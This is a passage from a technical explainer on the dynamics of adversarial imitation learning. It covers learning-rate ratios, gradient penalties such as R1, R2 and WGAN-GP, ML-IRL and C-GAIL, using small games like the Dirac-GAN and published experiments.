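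In their experiments, separate learning rates improved GANs on several image datasets and one text dataset. They report that with equal time scales, theory only guarantees that training returns infinitely often to a region around the solution, and that this region can be very large.

### A finite ratio can be enough

A ratio that grows forever is awkward in practice. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, study fixed ratios instead. With ratio m, the Jacobian of the joint update is

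J = [ −f_xx, −f_xy ; m f_yx, m f_yy ]

At the rest points considered here, neither f_yy nor the second derivative of φ is singular. Such a point is stable for all ratios above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point, where the payoff curves downwards in y and φ curves upwards in x. Any other such point that is stable at equal rates becomes unstable once the ratio is high enough.

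The example above shows where the threshold comes from. Its Jacobian has trace 1/4 − m and determinant 0.11m, so the origin is stable for m above 1/4. If the policy learns more than four times as fast as the classifier, it moves along the downward curvature in x before the classifier can respond, and both players move away from the origin. For m of 0.87 or more, both eigenvalues are real, so the players no longer rotate around the origin.

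Fiez and Ratliff give an example with two parameters per player where learning at equal rates is unstable and the threshold for stability is m = 2. In simulation, the players cycle at m = 2 and converge above it. The rotation disappears completely at m = 11.66. In another of their games, a rest point that is not even a local minimax point attracts the players at equal rates but repels them above m = 2. In simulations with m = 5 and m = 12, the players reached a nearby saddle point.

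Once the eigenvalues are real, raising the ratio further soon stops helping. Some eigenvalues grow in proportion to the ratio, but the others approach the fixed values that describe gradient descent on φ, so the slow player determines how long training takes. Fiez and Ratliff argue that a ratio growing without limit can also stall training in practice, because a discriminator that settles too quickly may leave the generator with almost no gradient. They prove that with a fixed ratio above the threshold, training with noisy gradients still converges from nearby starting points if both learning rates shrink together.

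These results are local, so the region from which training converges may be very small, and cycles can persist outside it. Computing the threshold requires the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which nobody knows before training a large network.

### The one-state game at different ratios

For p = ½, the logistic classifier and AIRL's reward, the linearised equations are

du/dt = −(m/4)(u + θ)

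dθ/dt = u/4

Their eigenvalues s solve

s² + (m/4)s + m/16 = 0

so s = ( −m ± √(m² − 4m) ) / 8. The rotation vanishes at m = 4. The table measures time as the policy's learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The last column gives the limit on the policy's learning rate when the players update simultaneously.

| m | Eigenvalues | Time to halve the distance | Policy's learning rate must be below |
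|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.00125 ± 0.025i | 555 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −0.0125 ± 0.078i | 55 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.125 ± 0.217i | 5.5 | 4 |
| 4 | −0.5 (twice) | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.28 and −2.22 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | −0.25 and −24.7 | 2.7 | 0.08 |

Below m = 4 the damping is m/8, so if the classifier learns ten times more slowly, convergence takes ten times as long. The players also circle the rest point more times as they approach it. At m = 0.01 they complete about two turns while halving their distance from it, compared with a fifth of a turn at m = 1.

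Convergence is fastest at m = 4. With a much faster classifier, the slow eigenvalue approaches −1/4, the rate at which θ converges when the classifier always plays its best response. Making the classifier much faster than the policy also requires lowering the policy's learning rate, because the classifier's learning rate has to stay below 8.

The critical ratio is about 6.9 for an expert with p = 0.9 and approaches 8 as the expert becomes deterministic. It also depends on the reward. The policy responds half as strongly to GAIL's reward, so a ratio of 2 is enough for p = ½. Multiplying the reward by a constant would therefore have much the same effect as changing the policy's learning rate. Heusel and colleagues similarly point out that in GANs, a player's learning rate doesn't directly determine how much it disturbs the other, so a generator may disturb the discriminator only slightly even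 when it has the higher learning rate.

### Why the Dirac-GAN still circles

In the Dirac-GAN, no ratio helps. If the classifier's learning rate is m times the generator's, the equations become

dθ/dt = w ℓ′(−wθ)

dw/dt = −m θ ℓ′(−wθ)

and mθ² + w² stays constant. The players now follow an ellipse instead of a circle, and near the rest point a higher m makes them go around faster. Mescheder and colleagues tried two-timescale training on this game and saw no sign of convergence. The linear one-state game has the same problem, since for p = ½ the quantity u²/2 + 2m cosh θ never changes.

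The Dirac-GAN violates the two-timescale theorem's premise about the best response. If the generator is at θ = 0.1, the logistic classifier can always increase its payoff by making w more negative, so it has no best response. At θ = 0, every w is equally good. In Fiez and Ratliff's terms, the rest point isn't a strict local minimax point because f_yy is zero there.

Limiting w to values between −1 and 1, as in a Wasserstein GAN with the linear payoff, guarantees that a best response exists, but that response jumps from 1 to −1 as θ passes from negative to positive. If the classifier always gives its best response, the generator moves towards 0 at constant speed. With a fixed step size h, the generator generally ends up stepping back and forth across 0, within h of it. Mescheder and colleagues prove that taking a fixed number of classifier steps per generator step generally doesn't lead to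 convergence here. They say that keeping the classifier exactly optimal, or two-timescale training, might work.

Taking several classifier steps per round is another way to make the classifier learn faster. For alternating updates on the original Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues show that taking n classifier steps per generator step only replaces the learning rate h with h√n in the eigenvalues. With the logistic loss and five classifier steps, both eigenvalues have absolute value 1 up to h = 1.79, and above that the rest point is unstable. The extra steps therefore lower the limit on the learning rate without adding damping.

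### When the policy should be faster

Now give the fast role to the policy. With a linear payoff and an entropy bonus of weight τ, the policy's best response in the one-state game is q = sigmoid(u/τ), which is unique and changes smoothly with u. The classifier's equation becomes

du/dt = 2( p − sigmoid(u/τ) )

This equation has only one variable, and the right side falls as u rises. So u converges without overshooting to τ log(p/(1 − p)), where the policy matches the expert.

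With finite steps, the classifier's learning rate α must be low enough to keep the policy's response to each update small. Each round multiplies a small error in u by 1 − 2αp(1 − p)/τ, so the error shrinks only if α is below τ/(p(1 − p)). For p = ½, this limit is 0.4 when τ = 0.1 and 0.004 when τ = 0.001.

Without the bonus, the limit is zero. The best response jumps from always picking action 2 to always picking action 1 when u becomes positive, and back when u becomes negative. As in the follow-the-leader example, only the learner's average choice approaches the expert's.

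A policy trained by gradient steps doesn't reach its best response immediately. Its equation with the bonus is dθ/dt = q(1 − q)(u − τθ), and the eigenvalues near the rest point solve

s² + p(1 − p)τ s + 2m p²(1 − p)² = 0

The rotation disappears for any p if m is at most τ²/8. For τ = 1, the policy has to learn at least 8 times as fast as the classifier, and for τ = 0.1, at least 800 times as fast. At higher m, the players still converge in continuous time, but they spiral.

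In both games, the player whose best response is unique and continuous should learn faster. With the logistic payoff, this is the classifier, because the payoff is curved in the classifier's scores. That curvature gives the classifier a well-defined best response for the policy to train against. With the linear payoff, which has no such curvature, it is the policy, because the entropy bonus makes the objective curved in the policy.

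In imitation learning theory, some analyses have the reward learn faster and others the policy. Many analyses of GAIL solve for the reward between policy steps. According to Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Guan and colleagues put the reward problem inside the policy problem and add a regulariser on the reward parameters, which makes the best reward unique. Zeng and colleagues update the policy faster than the reward.

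### Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

Let ω be the reward's parameters, and let π_ω be the policy that maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus of weight one. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, or ML-IRL, looks for the ω under which the expert's actions are most probable:

L(ω) = E_E[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_ω(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating L requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for π_ω. Its gradient, however, is simple:

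∇L(ω) = E_E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_{π_ω}[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This is also the gradient of the linear payoff when the policy gives its best response. For rewards that are linear in known features, Zeng and colleagues prove that maximising L is the dual of the problem of finding the highest-entropy policy among those whose expected features match the expert's.

Older algorithms compute π_ω from scratch after every change in the reward. ML-IRL improves the policy only once per round. In round k:

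1. The algorithm computes the current policy's soft Q-function under the current reward. Q(s,a) is the reward for taking a in s plus the discounted reward and entropy that follow.
2. It sets the new policy π_{k+1}(a|s) proportional to exp Q(s,a). This update is called soft policy iteration.
3. It samples one trajectory from the expert's recordings and one from the new policy.
4. On each trajectory, it adds up the discounted gradients of the reward. It then moves ω by α times the expert's sum minus the learner's.

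In the one-state game, Q is the reward, so a single policy update gives exactly sigmoid(u), the best response for τ = 1. When actions have later consequences, the policy needs several rounds to catch up with a change in the reward. A contraction argument gives the rate at which it catches up.

For a fixed reward, the optimal soft Q-function is a fixed point of the operator

T(Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ log Σ_{a′} exp Q(s′,a′) ]

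Suppose two Q-functions differ by at most ε everywhere. Adding ε to every Q(s′,a′) multiplies the sum by exp(ε), which raises its logarithm by ε. The logarithms for the two Q-functions therefore differ by at most ε, and after discounting, the outputs of T differ by at most γε. So T has only one fixed point, and each application multiplies Q's maximum distance from it by at most γ. Soft policy iteration produces a policy whose Q-function is at least T(Q) and at most the optimal Q-function, so its error shrinks at least as fast.

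The reward changes between rounds, which adds new error. If eₖ is the largest error in the soft Q-function in round k, the proof shows that

eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2L_q ‖ωₖ − ωₖ₋₁‖

where L_q bounds how fast Q can change with the reward's parameters. A smaller α lets the policy follow the reward more closely. How small it has to be depends strongly on the horizon. If L_r bounds the length of the reward's gradient, then L_q = L_r/(1 − γ) and the parameters move by at most 2αL_r/(1 − γ) per round. The error therefore settles at no more than 4αL_r²/(1 − γ)³. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 raises this bound a thousandfold.

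Zeng and colleagues set α = α₀/K^σ, where K is the planned number of rounds and σ is between 0 and 1. The step size is therefore constant within a run but smaller in longer runs. They bound two averages over the rounds. The first is the largest difference between log π_{k+1} and log π_ω, and the second is the squared length of ∇L:

average policy error = O(1/K) + O(1/K^σ)

average squared gradient = O(1/K^σ) + O(1/K^(1−σ)) + O(1/K)

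With a larger σ, the policy follows the reward more closely, but the reward takes longer to converge. At σ = ½ both averages shrink like 1/√K.

The theorem assumes exact soft Q-functions, a reward with bounded and Lipschitz gradients, and an environment in which every policy's state distribution converges at a geometric rate. It guarantees that the gradient is small on average over the run, but not necessarily in the last round. With a linear reward, L is concave, so any point with zero gradient maximises the likelihood, but with a neural-network reward such a point may be only a local solution.

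In experiments on simulated robots with a single expert trajectory, ML-IRL with a reward for state-action pairs scored 4,984 on the four-legged Ant, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. On Hopper, ML-IRL scored 3,122, GAIL 2,816 and the expert 3,593. With ten trajectories, GAIL reached 4,234 on Ant. All methods that used reinforcement learning were built on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains the policy together with a critic. But ML-IRL and GAIL differ in their payoffs as well as in which player learns faster, so the scores don't isolate the effect of learning speed.

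### Rewards and value estimates from wide networks

In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) remove the assumption of exact Q-functions and represent both the reward and the soft Q-function by two-layer ReLU networks. In each round, their single-loop algorithm takes one sampled learning step on the Q-network, averages its weights over the rounds so far, and derives the policy from the averaged network. It then takes one step on the reward, as in ML-IRL.

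For very wide networks, the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink like K^(−1/8). Halving them takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for ML-IRL with exact Q-functions. Narrower networks add an error that more training doesn't remove.

In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the Q-network's step size is K^(−3/4) in long runs, and the reward's is again α₀/K^σ. They give σ = −1/8 for the stated rate, but their theorem requires σ to be between 0 and 1, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. However, σ = 1/8 would still make the reward's steps much larger than the Q-network's, the reverse of the usual two-timescale condition. Any σ between 1/8 and 7/8 gives the same rate in their formula, and values above 3/4 also make the reward the slower learner.

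Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for very wide networks, a point with zero gradient is close to a global maximum of the likelihood. Such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters near its random starting point, which makes the payoff nearly concave in the reward's parameters. They describe this result as recovering the true reward, but their final bound only compares likelihoods, and different rewards can have the same likelihood. The proof also assumes that the soft Bellman operator remains a contraction when restricted to these networks, which is a strong condition.

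### Ratios in deep implementations

In the neural-network version of ML-IRL, Zeng and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.003 for SAC's policy and critic and 0.0001 for the reward, so m is 1/30. The actual difference in speed is much larger, because SAC trains for ten episodes between reward updates, and each reward update is a single gradient step. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, so if SAC makes one update per step, as is common, the policy takes up to 10,000 gradient steps for each reward step. Zhang and colleagues use the same learning rates and the same ten episodes. They also note that the theorem for ML-IRL doesn't cover the version with SAC, because SAC doesn't provide exact soft Q-functions.

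Ho and Ermon's published version of GAIL is much more balanced, with one classifier step and one TRPO step per round. It has no single learning-rate ratio, because TRPO doesn't use a fixed learning rate. But GAN implementations often update the discriminator more often than the generator. Wasserstein GANs, for example, take several discriminator steps per generator step.

Copying a ratio from one method to another can therefore be a mistake. In the one-state game with p = ½, a logistic classifier and AIRL's reward, m = 1/30 gives a damping of 0.004. Halving the distance to the rest point then takes about 166 units of time, 30 times as long as at equal rates. An entropy bonus of weight τ would add τ/8 to the damping, but for most experts it would also move the rest point away from the expert's policy.

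## Penalties that damp the circling

No step-size ratio stops the circling in the Dirac-GAN, or in the linear one-state game without an entropy bonus, because these games have no damping. A penalty on a property of the classifier, such as a steep output, can add damping by pushing the classifier to flatten out once the learner matches the expert.

Researchers also add penalties for other reasons, so a penalty that improves an imitation system hasn't necessarily damped anything. It could be doing any of four jobs:

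- adding damping near the rest point
- keeping the reward smooth in its inputs, so that similar state-action pairs earn similar rewards
- stopping the classifier from saturating, that is, from becoming so confident that it scores all of the learner's pairs almost alike
- reducing overfitting, where the classifier memorises a few demonstrations instead of learning what they have in common

*A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) sorts GAN techniques in a similar way, by whether they aim to achieve local convergence, limit the slope or prevent overfitting.

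### A cost on the slope

In the Dirac-GAN, nothing makes the classifier flatten its slope w when the generator's output θ reaches the real data at 0. Suppose the classifier now pays a cost of κw²/2. The equations become

dθ/dt = w ℓ′(−wθ)

dw/dt = −θ ℓ′(−wθ) − κw

The squared distance from the rest point, θ² + w², was constant without the penalty but now changes at the rate −2κw². It falls whenever the slope w isn't zero, and w can't stay at zero unless θ is zero too. Every run therefore converges to the rest point in continuous time.

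Near the rest point the eigenvalues solve s² + κs + ℓ′(0)² = 0, which gives the formula of Mescheder and colleagues:

s = −κ/2 ± √(κ²/4 − ℓ′(0)²)

The rotation disappears at the critical weight κ = 2|ℓ′(0)|, which is 1 for the logistic payoff and 2 for the linear one. The table gives values for the logistic payoff, along with a learning-rate limit for simultaneous updates.

| κ | Eigenvalues | Time to halve the distance | Learning rate must be below |
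|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.005 ± 0.5i | 139 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | 1.4 | 4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 28 | 0.2 |
| 100 | −0.0025 and −100 | 277 | 0.02 |

A penalty that is too strong makes convergence as slow as one that is too weak. An overly strong penalty keeps the classifier's slope so close to zero that the generator barely moves.

For the logistic payoff, a penalty of weight κ gives the same eigenvalues as adding normal noise of variance 2κ to both the real and the generated samples. The two match because Mescheder and colleagues took the idea for their penalty from one that Roth and colleagues had derived as an approximation to such noise. Unlike noise, the penalty doesn't change the samples.

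The same cost helps with a deterministic expert who always chooses the continuous action 0. When the learner's exploration noise has standard deviation σ, the eigenvalues now solve

s² + (σ²/4 + κ)s + 1/2 = 0

At σ = 0.1, a penalty with κ = 0.1 makes the distance halve in about 14 units of time instead of about 550, and the damping no longer depends on the learner staying imprecise.

### R1, R2 and their convergence theorem

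For general GANs, write g(x) for the classifier's raw score. Mescheder and colleagues define two penalties:

R1 = (κ/2) E_data[ ‖∇g(x)‖² ]

R2 = (κ/2) E_gen[ ‖∇g(x)‖² ]

R1 applies to the slope at real samples and R2 to the slope at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to κw²/2.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's analysis, all the damping comes from the classifier's block of the Jacobian, 2ℓ″(0)K, where K measures how strongly the classifier's parameters affect its scores on the data. The R1 penalty changes this block to 2ℓ″(0)K − κL, where L measures how strongly the parameters affect the slope of the scores at the data. In the Dirac-GAN, K is 0 but L is 1. The penalty therefore damps parameters that change the slope at the data without changing the scores there, which the payoff alone leaves undamped.

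The theorem of Mescheder and colleagues holds for either penalty, under these assumptions:

- The generator can produce the real distribution exactly, and the classifier's score is then zero on the data and in a small region around them.
- The payoff satisfies ℓ′(0) ≠ 0 and ℓ″(0) < 0. (An extension covers the linear payoff.)
- Near the rest point, the parameter settings that solve the game form a smooth surface. Any step off this surface by the classifier changes its scores or slopes on the data, measured to second order.
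- The classifier is expressive enough to detect any small deviation of the generator from the real distribution.

If training starts close enough to the rest point and the learning rate is small enough, both simultaneous and alternating updates converge to the set of equivalent solutions. The rate is at least linear, meaning their distance from that set shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Convergence no longer requires the real and generated samples to occupy the same region, a condition the Dirac-GAN violated.

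The theorem applies only near the solution, and *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with R1 can still diverge in practice. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on images of stacked digits, which come in 1,000 equally common combinations. With R1 alone, both an ordinary GAN and a variant that scores each generated image relative to a real one diverged early, as the classifier's gradient exploded on the generated images. For the variant, no R1 weight between 0.1 and 100 prevented this, although Huang and colleagues prove that R1 makes the variant locally convergent.

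With R1 and R2 together, both versions trained stably. The ordinary GAN produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations, and the paired variant produced all of them. Near the solution, real and generated samples coincide, so adding R2 there only doubles the weight of R1. Since changing the weight didn't help, the benefit must come from R2 keeping the classifier smooth where the generator's samples are, even when they are far from the data. The experiment therefore supports smoothness as the explanation more than local damping. R1 alone can be enough in other systems, and Mescheder and colleagues used it to train image GANs at resolutions up to 1024 × 1024.

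### Why a target slope of one fails

The gradient penalty most common in imitation learning comes from WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN. It pulls the classifier's slope towards 1 instead of 0, at points drawn from the lines between real and generated samples, because a Wasserstein GAN requires a classifier whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit, here 1. The best such classifier has slope 1 along these lines.

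In the Dirac-GAN with a linear payoff, the cost is κ(|w| − 1)²/2, and the equations are

dθ/dt = w

dw/dt = −θ − κ sign(w)(|w| − 1)

The generator stays still only if w is 0, but the penalty pushes any small nonzero slope away from 0. The squared distance θ² + w² changes at the rate 2κ|w|(1 − |w|), which is positive when |w| is between 0 and 1, so small circles grow. Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of updates per player doesn't converge to the rest point.

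Solving the equations separately for positive and negative slopes shows that, for κ = 1, the generator settles into a cycle between −1.39 and 1.39. For κ of 2 or more, it comes to rest, but at a distance κ from the data, where the payoff and the penalty push the slope in opposite directions with equal force.

A one-sided version of the penalty applies only to slopes above 1. In the same game, it shrinks large circles until the slope stays within that limit. It then has no further effect, so the players circle forever.

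Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP has worked well in practice, so either real systems get their damping from another source, or they benefit from the penalty in another way.

### Discrete actions

A penalty on the input slope has no direct meaning when actions are discrete, because there are no actions between "left" and "right" over which to measure a slope. A program can encode each action as a vector and penalise the slope with respect to that vector, but the result depends on the encoding and on the classifier's output for inputs that never occur.

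Penalising the scores themselves avoids this problem. In the one-state game with a linear payoff, let the classifier pay κ(w1² + w2²)/2. The difference between its scores, u, then follows

du/dt = 2(p − q) − κu

and the policy's equation stays the same. For p = ½, the linearised equations are du/dt = −θ/2 − κu and dθ/dt = u/4, so the eigenvalues solve

s² + κs + 1/8 = 0

The damping rate is κ/2 until the penalty weight κ reaches 0.71, where the rotation disappears. The quantity u²/2 + 2 cosh θ, which is constant without the penalty, now decreases at the rate κu², so runs converge from every starting point. The rest point is still q = p and u = 0.

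The best weight depends on the expert. The critical weight is 2√2 p(1 − p), which is 0.71 for p = 0.5 but only 0.028 for p = 0.99. If a system used 0.71 for the expert with p = 0.99, halving the distance would take about 2,500 units of time instead of 50. An environment with many states may contain both kinds of expert behaviour, so no single weight suits every state.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, weight the squared reward of each pair by how often the expert and the learner visit it, and use the resulting curvature to prove faster statistical rates. They note that such a penalty limits the size of the reward but does not necessarily make it smooth in its inputs. Near the rest point of the one-state game, a linear classifier with this penalty at weight 1 behaves just like a logistic classifier with twice the learning rate, so cross-entropy training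 in effect already includes a squared-score penalty.

An entropy bonus adds damping on the policy's side. With the linear payoff, equal learning rates and p = ½, the eigenvalue equation from the analysis of step sizes becomes

s² + (τ/4)s + 1/8 = 0

The entropy bonus gives a damping of τ/8, so τ has to be four times as large as κ to have the same effect. With a linear payoff, the penalty or the bonus alone leaves the policy's rest point at q = p, but using both moves it. This is because u must be nonzero to hold the policy at p against the bonus, and the penalty pulls u towards zero. For p = 0.9 and κ = τ = 0.1, the policy settles at q = 0.89.

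A penalty on squared scores can also fail to damp the circling. In the Dirac-GAN, the score is always 0 at the real data and wθ at the generated sample, so the penalty is of fourth order in the distance from the rest point and doesn't change the eigenvalues. Only a penalty on the slope damps the circling in this case.

### C-GAIL's controller

Luo and colleagues approach the problem through control theory, which adds a correction term, called a controller, to a system's equations to steer it towards a desired state. Their one-step version of GAIL follows a single state-action pair. Let c be the probability of the state. The controlled equations are

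dD/dt = c π_E/D − c π/(1 − D) − k(D − ½)

dπ/dt = −c log(2(1 − D)) − cτ log(π/π_E) + α(π/π_E − 1)

The last term of the first equation pulls the classifier D towards ½ with strength k. In the second equation, the controller cancels whatever would otherwise move the policy at the desired state, including the effect of the entropy bonus. Both right-hand sides are zero when D = ½ and π = π_E, so the desired state is now a rest point.

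The Jacobian at that point has

trace = −8cπ_E − k − (cτ − α)/π_E

determinant = (8cπ_E + k)(cτ − α)/π_E + 4c²

If k ≥ 0 and α ≤ cτ, the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, so the point is asymptotically stable. Luo and colleagues state stricter conditions, partly because a sign error turns 4c² into −4c² in their determinant, but their conditions are still sufficient.

With the correct determinant, the one-step system is stable even at k = 0. The proof depends instead on the policy's controller, which makes the desired state a rest point. But that controller contains π_E, the policy that the algorithm is meant to learn. The deployed method, C-GAIL, therefore controls only the classifier, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

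C-GAIL subtracts k(D − ½)²/2 from the classifier's objective for both the expert's and the learner's pairs. Near D = ½, this increases the curvature of the cross-entropy by a fraction k/4. In the one-state game with p = ½ and GAIL's reward, the time to halve the distance falls from 5.5 to 4.4 at k = 1, but rises to about 19 at k = 10 because the classifier responds too weakly. In the Dirac-GAN, the penalty has the same weakness as penalizing squared scores.

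If the policy receives an entropy bonus, penalizing only the classifier moves the rest point further from p. For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the policy rests at q = 0.859 without the penalty, 0.850 at k = 1 and 0.78 at k = 10. A stronger penalty pulls D harder towards one half, so the gap between q and p must be larger before the classifier's reward offsets the bonus.

The penalty could also prevent saturation, but only if it is strong. For a pair that only the expert visits, the classifier maximises log D − k(D − ½)²/2. The best D is 1 for k up to 2, then decreases as k grows, reaching 0.65 at k = 10.

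### What happened in C-GAIL's experiments

Luo and colleagues added the penalty to the original GAIL and to GAIL-DAC, a version that needs less interaction because it reuses old experience. They report that, with GAIL-DAC and four demonstrations, the penalty cut the range of the oscillations about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker. On all five tasks, the distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions at the end of training was less than half what it was without the penalty.

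The next table gives final returns with standard deviations for some of their other experiments. The Atari games use GAIL, and the last four rows use a diffusion-based variant of GAIL with a single demonstration.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (GAIL) | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 | 2,408 |
| Half-Cheetah (GAIL) | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 | 3,465 |
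| BeamRider | 1,088 ± 559 | 1,835 ± 382 | 2,637 |
| Pong | −1.7 ± 18.1 | 0.3 ± 8.9 | 21.3 |
| Q\*bert | −7 ± 25 | 429 ± 13 | 599 |
| Seaquest | 1,474 ± 202 | 1,389 ± 80 | 1,840 |
| Hero | 13,943 ± 67 | 23,913 ± 33 | 27,814 |
| Hopper (diffusion) | 3,382 ± 143 | 3,388 ± 41 | 3,402 |
| Half-Cheetah (diffusion) | 5,362 ± 97 | 4,837 ± 31 | 4,463 |
| Ant (diffusion) | 5,143 ± 90 | 4,207 ± 37 | 4,228 |
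| Walker (diffusion) | 6,292 ± 98 | 6,344 ± 34 | 6,717 |

The standard deviation fell in every row, usually by more than half. The return also fell in three rows. On Seaquest the drop is small compared with the spread. On the diffusion-based Half-Cheetah and Ant, the uncontrolled learner had outperformed the expert, and the penalty brought the return closer to the expert's level, which is better for imitation but worse if the goal is a high return.

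The reason the penalty works is harder to establish. Luo and colleagues tried k = 0.1, 1 and 10 with the original GAIL, and at all three values the return approached the expert's earlier and oscillated less. But k = 0.1 adds only 2.5% to the curvature near D = ½, and it doesn't prevent saturation. Unless the small games are badly misleading, neither added curvature nor protection against saturation can explain a clear improvement at that setting. The experiments are good evidence that C-GAIL steadies training, but not that the mechanism in the proof is responsible.

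### Smooth rewards and the critic

Algorithms like GAIL-DAC are off-policy, meaning they train on experience from earlier policies as well as the current one. They rely on a critic, a model that estimates long-run reward. The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means it fits its estimate for one step to the reward plus its own estimate for the next step.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that a smooth reward is essential when the critic is trained by bootstrapping. A classifier that overfits the demonstrations produces a reward with narrow peaks. Bootstrapping carries these peaks into the critic, and the policy then moves toward them. A single peak has less influence if the algorithm instead adds up the rewards of a whole run.

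The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with up to ten demonstrations. Without a gradient penalty, the off-policy learner collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, which limits the classifier's slope by rescaling its weights, helped slightly. Adding randomly softened labels for the expert's pairs helped considerably more, but the learner still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, it came close to the expert's performance.

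In on-policy GAIL, the learner reached its best performance with or without the penalty. Without it, learning was faster on Ant and Half-Cheetah but slower on Hopper, Walker and the much harder Humanoid. If circling between the policy and the classifier were the main problem, the penalty should have mattered in both settings, so the difference fits the critic-based explanation better.

Blondé and colleagues used the penalty with a target slope of 1, which pushes the Dirac-GAN away from its rest point. The one-sided version, which adds no damping once the slope is below 1, performed about equally well. So their learner needed a limit on the slope rather than a force that flattens the classifier at the end of training.

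They also derive how the smoothness of the reward carries over to the true long-run reward, which the critic tries to estimate. Suppose that the environment and the policy are deterministic, and that a small change in the current state-action pair changes the next pair by at most L times as much. If the reward has a slope of at most δ, then a reward j steps ahead changes by at most δLʲ per unit of change now. Adding up the discounted effects gives a slope for the long-run reward of at most

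δ(1 + γL + γ²L² + …) = δ/(1 − γL)

provided that γL is below 1. Blondé and colleagues publish a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C plays the role of L². But their proof assumes that the squared length of a sum is at most the sum of the squared lengths, which is false when the terms point in the same direction. For γL = 0.9, the correct bound is 10δ, whereas theirs would be 2.3δ.

With γ = 0.99, the condition requires L to be below about 1.01, and L is probably higher than that for a robot about to lose its balance. Once γL is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, so even a smooth reward can have a steep long-run value.

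### Comparing regularisers on a large scale

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of settings at random. For the classifier, they compared seven regularisers:

- the gradient penalty
- spectral normalisation
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
- weight decay, a cost on large weights
- mixup, which trains on blends of examples
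- PUGAIL, a loss that treats the learner's pairs as unlabelled instead of as negative examples
- an entropy bonus for the classifier's own output

Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly worse. On the four easiest tasks (Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant), regularisation brought little or no improvement, and agents achieved excellent results without it. It mattered more on Humanoid and on tasks with a robotic hand.

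This contradicts the claim that off-policy imitation can't work without a gradient penalty, since Blondé and colleagues had found the penalty necessary on those four tasks. In a later version of their paper, they reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly, and that their claim applies to their computational setting. This explains why other regularisers can replace the penalty, but not why unregularised agents succeeded on the easier tasks.

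The learning rate may be part of the answer. Without a regulariser, Orsini and colleagues got the best results when the classifier's learning rate was 10⁻⁶, which was 100 to 300 times lower than the reinforcement learning agent's. Most of the regularised classifiers were much less sensitive to the rate. Damping can't explain this finding, because slowing the classifier down weakens the damping in the one-state game with a logistic classifier. A slow classifier has less opportunity to overfit or saturate, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate acts as a regulariser.

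The results for the entropy bonus are relevant to C-GAIL because a bonus for uncertain outputs also pulls D towards one half. Near that value, a bonus of weight b has the same effect as C-GAIL's penalty with k = 4b. The best weight was about 0.03, which corresponds to k = 0.12. Classifiers with this bonus still behaved much like unregularised ones and also needed a very low learning rate. However, Orsini and colleagues used a different measure from the C-GAIL study, average performance over the whole of training, so their results don't show whether the bonus reduced oscillation.

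The effects of damping the circling and limiting the slope are also hard to separate by comparing regularisers. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay on w is the same as the gradient penalty, so it does both. Spectral normalisation limits the slope without damping. It did best, which suggests that the slope limit matters more on these tasks, but the differences were small.

A target slope of 1 was slightly better than 0 in most environments, the opposite of what we would expect from the Dirac-GAN. The clear exception was a hammering task with human demonstrations, where 0 did significantly better.

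Human demonstrations also gave the strongest evidence about overfitting. Orsini and colleagues compared them with demonstrations from trained agents on the door and hammer tasks. The human demonstrations benefited more from regularisation and worked better with smaller classifiers and lower learning rates. All three make it harder for a classifier to memorise one person's quirks.

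## What sequential control takes away from the GAN guarantees

The small games show how cycling arises, but they imperfectly predict how real imitation systems behave. One reason is that the GAN theorems rely on assumptions that can fail once the learner's actions affect later states.

One important result does carry over. Suppose the classifier has a separate score for every state-action pair, episodes never end early, there is no entropy bonus, and both players follow exact gradients. GAIL's payoff depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, which can therefore replace the distribution of generated samples in the analysis of Nagarajan and Kolter. At the desired state, the Jacobian, with the classifier's scores first, is

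J = [ −K/2, −R/2 ; Rᵀ/2, 0 ]

K is a diagonal matrix of the expert's occupancies, and R contains the rate at which each occupancy changes with each policy parameter. If the expert gives every action a positive probability, K damps every relevant score, and runs that start close enough to the desired state converge to it or to an equivalent one. Acting over many steps doesn't destroy local stability by itself. The difficulties come from conditions that real training doesn't meet and from behavior further from the desired state.

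| What GAN analyses use | Imitation over many steps | Partial repair |
|---|---|---|
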